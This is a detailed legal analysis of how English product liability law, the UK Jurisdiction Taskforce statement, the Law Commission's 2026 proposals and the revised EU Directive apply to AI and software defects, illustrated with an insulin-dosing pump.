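Suppose instead that the dosing program is an app that the wearer downloads to a phone and uses to control another company's pump. If the app's code causes an overdose, a claim against its developer probably fails for lack of a product, whether the flaw was original, arrived in an update or developed through learning. The phone and the pump both work as their makers intended, though the pump's maker may be liable if its pump should have refused so large a dose.

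The UKJT took the same view of standalone software in its Legal Statement on liability for AI harms, published on 7 July 2026. It reasoned that the 1987 Act requires goods, and that "pure software" is unlikely to be goods. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chaired the Taskforce at the time, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

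The Taskforce seems to regard it as probable, but not certain, that the Act excludes standalone software. Summaries of its statement differ on how firm the exclusion is. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* says the Act is "unlikely" to cover such software. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* says the Act will "generally" apply only where AI forms part of a physical product, while SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) says "typically". Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) puts pure software and AI supplied as a service outside the Act. Whittaker's account deserves some extra weight because LawtechUK's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* lists Tom Whittaker among the experts the drafters consulted. Pinsent Masons described the position as "not clear", but it was commenting on the draft of January 2026.

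The statement is not legally binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but English judges have adopted the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. A trial judge would probably find this one persuasive too, particularly because it agrees with the older English cases on goods. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be", so the statement does not defend the present rule.

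APIL warned that merely adding software to the Act would leave several questions open. The ten-year limit on claims might run from the first download or from a later update. Many developers are abroad, and APIL asked whether a consumer who downloads an update from another country could be its importer. That seems unlikely, because the Act makes importers liable only if they import a product to supply it commercially. The more realistic danger is that there is no importer, and the injured person has to pursue a foreign developer.

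### Proving that an opaque system was defective

Even where the 1987 Act clearly applies, as it does to the pump, the wearer must prove a defect. In the UKJT draft's example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house, the claimant must show that the fridge was defective, but it makes no difference whether the fault lay in its AI system or in an ordinary electrical part. The Taskforce did not expect AI to complicate product liability cases, a view that APIL called misleading.

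APIL predicted that the fridge maker would blame the manufacturer of the AI chip, probably a foreign company, and that the claimant would have to pursue that company instead. This seems to overstate the legal difficulty, because the producer of a finished product is liable for defects in its components. APIL's point about evidence is stronger. If the fridge catches fire after an update, its owner has the fridge but probably can't access the software, and may struggle to obtain it before starting a claim.

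A defect would be harder to prove in the insulin pump than in the fridge. A sound fridge doesn't normally catch fire, so the fire itself suggests a defect. But people who take insulin can develop dangerously low blood sugar after a missed meal or unusual exercise, even when their pumps work well. The wearer would need the pump's record of readings and doses, and might also need a copy of the program as it was on the day of the accident. If the pump has kept learning since then, that version may no longer exist. Statistics may not help much either, because each pump has adapted to a different person, whereas the claimants in the metal hip cases could look for a pattern across many similar implants.

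The UKJT considers that English law can respond to such difficulties. If a defendant's failure to keep records has contributed to the uncertainty, a court can draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Experts could run simulations with different inputs or safety limits. In rare cases, such as *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where science could not show which exposure had caused the harm, courts have accepted proof that the defendant materially increased the risk. APIL objects that nobody knows whether courts will be so accommodating in AI cases, so law firms may refuse to take them on. Its concern seems justified, since claimants who cannot find a lawyer are unlikely to benefit from a sympathetic rule.

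Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, sees a more basic problem in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). Duffourc argues that traditional products have static conditions, while products with AI components exhibit "behavior". Fault rules can hold people and companies to standards of behaviour, but not products. Duffourc is writing about US litigation and proposes a new category of "risk management defects".

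The objection has less force against the entitled expectations test, which is about how safe a product is and does not require a broken part. A court can hold that the public is entitled to expect a pump not to overdose its wearer, whatever led to the dose. But the wearer still has to point to something that was already wrong with the pump in March 2024, such as a missing limit or an unstable method of learning, because what it did in November 2026 is not a condition it had then. That comes close to examining how well the company managed the risk, the kind of inquiry Mr Justice Burton refused to make in the hepatitis case. Under the more flexible approach in *Wilkes* and *Gee*, a court has more room to make that inquiry, but the company can also argue that a better safeguard was impracticable.

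### What contract and negligence offer instead

Where strict liability is unavailable, the UKJT expects businesses in the supply chain to allocate liability between themselves mainly by contract. Contract may be less useful to the injured person, since a patient who received the dosing app from a hospital may have no contract with anyone.

In negligence, the app's user must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, causing a foreseeable injury. The UKJT considers that the developer of a narrowly targeted application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, may owe a duty to patients if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. An insulin app seems to fit that description. The developer of a foundation model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. A user who ignored warnings may also receive less compensation.

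The UKJT also thinks that a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has previously sent out updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman acknowledges that this could discourage companies from making their software safer, but expects fear of liability for not updating to have a stronger effect. The pump company's history of updates may strengthen a negligence claim against it, but it has a defence to strict liability because the flaw arrived in an update.

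APIL worried that courts might treat newly learned behaviour as an intervening act, which would break the causal link between the developer's decisions and the injury. The Taskforce's final statement is fairly reassuring. Pinsent Masons quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. In negligence, an injured user still has to prove carelessness. A developer that tested its app well, monitored it and set sensible limits may not have been careless, in which case the user bears the loss. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the general position similarly.

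Hospital patients may also have a claim against the NHS trust. The UKJT considers that a trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep its patients safe. The UKJT expanded its discussion of such duties after the consultation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The duty is less certain to cover a pump or app that a patient uses at home.

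The ten-year long-stop applies only to claims under the 1987 Act, so someone injured by the pump in 2035 could still sue the company in negligence.

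## The Law Commission's proposals of October 2026, compared with the EU rules

In a consultation paper published on 8 October 2026, the Law Commission proposed that strict liability should cover standalone software. It also proposed changes to whom a claimant can sue, what the claimant must prove and how long a claim lasts. These proposals are provisional, and the Commission may change or drop any of them after reading the responses.

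The 1987 Act aimed to help people who know far less than the producer about how a product works, but the Commission has heard that claiming under it can be difficult. It is uncertain what courts should consider when deciding whether a product is defective, and the few reported cases suggest that claimants struggle to prove defect and causation in technically complex disputes. Online platforms have also changed how people buy products. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) also gave a commercial reason for the review, which was to help insurers price the risk of new technology.

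The Commission lists its key proposals in ten short points. The list omits the options the Commission rejected and the exact conditions of each rule, and those conditions matter a good deal for AI systems.

### Software, supply and platform design

The proposed definition of "product" includes software and AI systems, whether supplied on a physical medium or digitally. That would end the argument over whether software is "goods". The developer of a downloaded dosing app would be the producer of a product, as would a software company that sends its code to a carmaker over the internet. Hobbyists who give code away would probably remain outside the regime, because the Commission intends to keep the existing defences, one of which protects most people who supply products outside any business.

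The definition of "supply" would need to change as well as the definition of "product". Section 46 of the 1987 Act defines supply through a list of transactions, such as selling, hiring out, lending or giving away goods. Someone who pays a monthly fee to use a chatbot on a company's server has not clearly bought, hired or borrowed anything. The company could accept that its chatbot was a product and still argue that it had never supplied it, which is a complete defence. The Law Commission's wider definition would count delivery "by download or other digital means" as supply, which seems broad enough to cover software that stays on a remote server.

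The wider definition could also help people injured after a faulty update. If an update is software, and sending it is supply, a claimant can argue that the update is a separate product with its own relevant time. If that argument succeeded, the manufacturer could not defend the claim by showing that the original device was safe when sold. However, the ten points do not mention updates, so a court or Parliament might still treat an update as a change to the old product. The revised Directive expressly removes the defence for later defects where the cause is software within the manufacturer's control.

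The Commission would also include "the design components and features of social media and other online platforms", which the Directive does not single out. These might include an endless feed or a system that chooses the next video. A family could argue that a platform was defective because it kept recommending self-harm videos to a child, even though other users had made the videos. The platform would probably reply that the harm came from information, as in the horseradish case. Courts would find it hard to separate design from content because a recommendation system mainly selects content, and the ten points do not include a test for doing so.

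### Defendants and modified products

Many app developers are based abroad, so an injured user in Britain may have nobody they can easily sue. The Law Commission proposes making three more kinds of business potentially liable: fulfilment service providers, online marketplaces and the UK authorised representatives of foreign manufacturers. Fulfilment providers handle physical goods, so only the other two would give software users someone else to sue.

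How much this helps depends on when a marketplace becomes liable. If an app store were liable for a defective app in the same way as its developer, the user would nearly always have a solvent defendant, but if it were liable only when it failed to identify the developer, it could usually avoid liability by supplying a name and a foreign address. The Directive follows the second approach, and only for some marketplaces. APIL's *The UK's new product safety framework* (2026), a response to a separate government consultation, argued for joint and several liability, which would let a consumer recover full compensation from the marketplace. It also recommended that every marketplace appoint a responsible person based in the UK.

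The Commission also proposes to clarify who is liable after a substantial modification. Suppose a company takes another developer's medical model, retrains it on new data and sells the result. If the retraining introduced the fault, the 1987 Act may leave an injured patient without a claim against either company, whereas the Directive treats the company that retrained the model as the manufacturer. The Directive's recitals also accept that a system can modify itself by learning. The Commission's key proposals do not indicate whether it can, and they do not define a substantial modification.

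### Defects, and the date for judging them

The proposed "clearer and more structured framework" for defects could settle the disagreement between the hepatitis case and the later hip cases about which factors a court may consider. This matters for AI because a diagnostic tool might make fewer mistakes than doctors overall but occasionally miss a tumour that any doctor would see. The developer would want the court to consider the tool's overall record, while the patient would want it to focus on the missed tumour. The ten points do not list the factors a court would consider.

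The proposals also do not specify the date at which a court would judge the product, which may be the most important question for learning systems. The Directive extends that date to when the manufacturer's control ends. The Law Commission proposes to keep the existing defences, with "updates" so that they work for digital products, but its key proposals do not explain what the updates would be.

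Two of those defences matter for a defect that arises or is discovered after supply. One is the development risks defence. It could continue to depend on what anyone could have discovered at the time of supply, or it could cover the whole period in which the producer can send repairs, as the Directive's version appears to. It is not known which version the Commission prefers.

A producer has a separate defence for later defects, meaning those that did not exist when the product was supplied. Modernising the development risks defence would not help someone injured by a faulty update unless Parliament also changed the defence for later defects or treated the update as a new product.

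### The presumption and the sharing of risk

The Law Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". Its key proposals do not specify what would trigger the presumption. The wording also leaves unclear whether such difficulties are a condition for both measures or only for risk sharing.

Once a claimant had proved whatever facts trigger the presumption, the defendant would have to disprove the defect. A pump company, for example, might produce the dosing record to show that the program behaved correctly. If it succeeded, the claim would fail; otherwise, the claimant would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

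Proving causation could be a serious obstacle. The Directive has presumptions of both defect and causation, but the ten points include only a presumption of defect, although the Commission recognises that claimants have trouble proving both. Even if a court presumed that the dosing program was defective, the wearer might still have to show that the program, and not a missed meal, caused the loss of consciousness. The ten points also contain no equivalent of the Directive's special disclosure rules. English courts can already order parties to disclose documents, sometimes before a claim begins, so this omission may make less difference in practice than it appears to.

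Risk-sharing would depart further from ordinary practice. A court normally awards full damages if the claimant's case is more likely than not to be right, and nothing otherwise. English law has occasionally made exceptions, as in *Barker v Corus* (2006), where several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and nobody could establish which exposure had caused their mesothelioma, a cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable only for a share that reflected its contribution to the risk. Within months, Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma, so that victims could again recover the full amount from any responsible employer.

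The Commission's key proposals do not make clear whether it has anything like *Barker* in mind. They do not specify what share of damages a defendant would pay or how a defendant could avoid paying it. If an injury is worth £100,000 and there is a 40% chance that a defective program caused it, the claimant now recovers nothing. A share based on probability would produce £40,000, and a fixed half would produce £50,000. The law would also need a rule for a claimant with a 60% chance, who now recovers the full £100,000 and would receive less under the same formula.

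Sharing would sometimes make a company pay for an injury it probably did not cause. But if there were a 40% chance that its product had caused the injury in each of a thousand cases, paying 40% of the damages in every case would roughly match the harm the product had caused. Under the present rule, the company might pay nothing in any of them. The Directive's presumption for complex cases may add little to the ordinary English standard of proof, so it may miss claimants with weaker cases. Sharing could help those claimants, provided that they did not first have to meet that standard.

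### Damage and time limits

Under the 1987 Act, a freelance designer who uses a laptop mainly for work may recover nothing if it burns, even if the family also uses it every evening. The Law Commission would allow claims for such mixed-use property, and for destroyed or corrupted data, such as family photographs that a faulty backup program erases. The Directive covers both, but excludes data used for professional purposes. The Commission's ten points do not mention that exclusion, or the Act's £275 threshold for property claims.

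The Commission also proposes a "new framework" for psychiatric harm, but the key proposals do not set out its terms. The Act's definition of personal injury already includes impairment of a person's "mental condition", but it does not specify who can claim for it. A parent who develops a psychiatric illness after watching a robot lawnmower injure a child would face strict limits on a claim in negligence, and it is uncertain whether the same limits apply under the Act. The framework may matter most for social media, where the alleged injury is often psychiatric.

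The long-stop would remain ten years in ordinary cases but become 25 years for latent harm. The Directive makes a similar extension for personal injuries that are slow to appear. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a legal guide that predates the proposals, argues for this change. It says a strict limit can extinguish claims before people could reasonably know what had injured them, and can prevent group claims from gathering enough claimants. It adds that 25 years would still give producers a final date. However, producers would have to keep records and arrange insurance for much longer.

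The extension would not necessarily help someone injured by the heating system that turns dangerous in its eleventh year, because a fire causes harm immediately. The claimant would need the Commission's other change, under which the long-stop restarts after a substantial modification "by a producer". An update that transformed the system might qualify. A change the system learned from the household's data fits the phrase less easily, because the producer designed the learning but did not make the change.

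### The three regimes side by side

| | 1987 Act, in force | Revised Directive, for products marketed from 9 December 2026 | Law Commission, provisional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Goods and electricity; probably not standalone software | Includes software, however supplied | Includes software, AI systems and platform design features |
| **Time of judging defect** | Usually when the producer supplied it | When marketed or, if later, when the manufacturer's control ends | Not specified in the key proposals |
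| **Updates and learning** | Defence if the defect arose after supply | No such defence for software within the manufacturer's control | Wider "supply" and updated defences; treatment of learning not specified |
| **Proof** | Claimant proves defect and causation | Disclosure orders; presumptions of defect and causation | Presumption of defect; risk-sharing in exceptional cases |
| **Damage** | Injury and mainly private property | Adds mixed-use property and non-professional data; includes recognised psychological injury | Adds mixed-use property and data; new psychiatric framework |
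| **Long-stop** | Ten years | Ten years, or 25 for latent injury; restarts after substantial modification | Ten years, or 25 for latent harm; restarts after a producer's substantial modification |

If the insulin-dosing program reached patients after both newer regimes had begun, the Directive would cover it either as part of a pump or as an app. The manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that the flaw came from its own update or from learning within its control. Under the Law Commission's proposals, an app user could claim for a flaw present from the start. Someone injured by an update would have a better argument than today, but the outcome would depend on how Parliament treated updates and the defence for later defects. A patient whose program had learned to give overdoses might still have to argue that its method of learning was unsafe from the start.

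### Matching the EU or diverging from it

Claimant and business lawyers set out the main arguments before seeing the proposals. Freshfields found "unmistakeable echoes" of the EU reforms in the terms of reference. The October list supports that reading, since most of its ten points have a close counterpart in the Directive.

The case for matching the EU rules is largely practical. Chambers notes that many manufacturers and supply chains cross borders, and that British claimants may have parallel claims in the EU. A company that sells the same app in the EU and Britain already has to prepare for the Directive, so a similar British rule should add little to its compliance work. Northern Ireland must also adopt the Directive, as CMS's *Product Liability reform* explains, so a different rule in Great Britain would split the law within the United Kingdom. In a 2023 response on product safety rules,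 APIL warned that a separate British system would burden businesses and consumers and could make some products more expensive or unavailable. That warning applies less directly to compensation rules, which do not require a manufacturer to build a different product.

Freshfields cautioned in December 2025 that strongly pro-claimant reform could deter investment. But investors would presumably compare the potential cost of a British claim with that of a French or German one, and copying the Directive would keep the difference small. A stronger reason to diverge is that parts of the Directive suit English courts badly or remain untested. Britain could, for instance, define when a manufacturer's control ends, or write a presumption that works with the English standard of proof. It seems best to follow the EU on what counts as a product and on responsibility for updates, where differences would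 mostly create confusion, but for Britain to write its own rules of evidence.

APIL also wanted "opt-out" group actions, which are not on the October list. In these, one representative claims for everyone affected except those who withdraw. Competition law already allows them. They could be valuable for software, because a single bad update may damage the data of a million people, few of whom would sue alone.

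### Cyber breaches and the responsibility of AI developers

In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the work will build on the Law Commission's review. It is not yet known which department will lead it, or whether ministers want a right to compensation, legal duties on software vendors, or both.

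The Commission's proposals would not cover most of the losses behind that pledge. Martin cites an estimate that the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. Such losses are mainly business losses, like halted production, and the ten points do not extend the 1987 Act to purely financial loss. A consumer whose private files were destroyed because of insecure software might have a claim under the proposals, but a supplier that lost orders would not.

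*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found more broadly that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. The committee of MPs and peers wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties on developers, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026).

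The Law Commission's proposals would address part of that concern. If an AI system injured someone, its developer would owe them compensation directly, regardless of its contract with the deployer. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights was also concerned with discrimination and invasions of privacy. A worker whom an AI system wrongly flags for discipline has usually suffered no injury or property damage, so wider product liability would not help them.

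### The timetable

After the consultation closes on 14 January 2027, the Law Commission will prepare its final report, expected late that year. The report's recommendations will have no legal force. The government would decide whether to accept them, and only Parliament could amend the Act. Although the Commission reviews the law of England and Wales, the Westminster Parliament can also change product liability law for Scotland.

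Reform could be slow. The Law Commissions published their final report on automated vehicles in January 2022, and the resulting Act became law in May 2024. A similar interval would put product liability reform in early 2030. When Parliament introduced strict liability in 1987, it excluded products that their producers had already supplied. If it did the same again, software supplied before the new law took effect would stay under the present rules.
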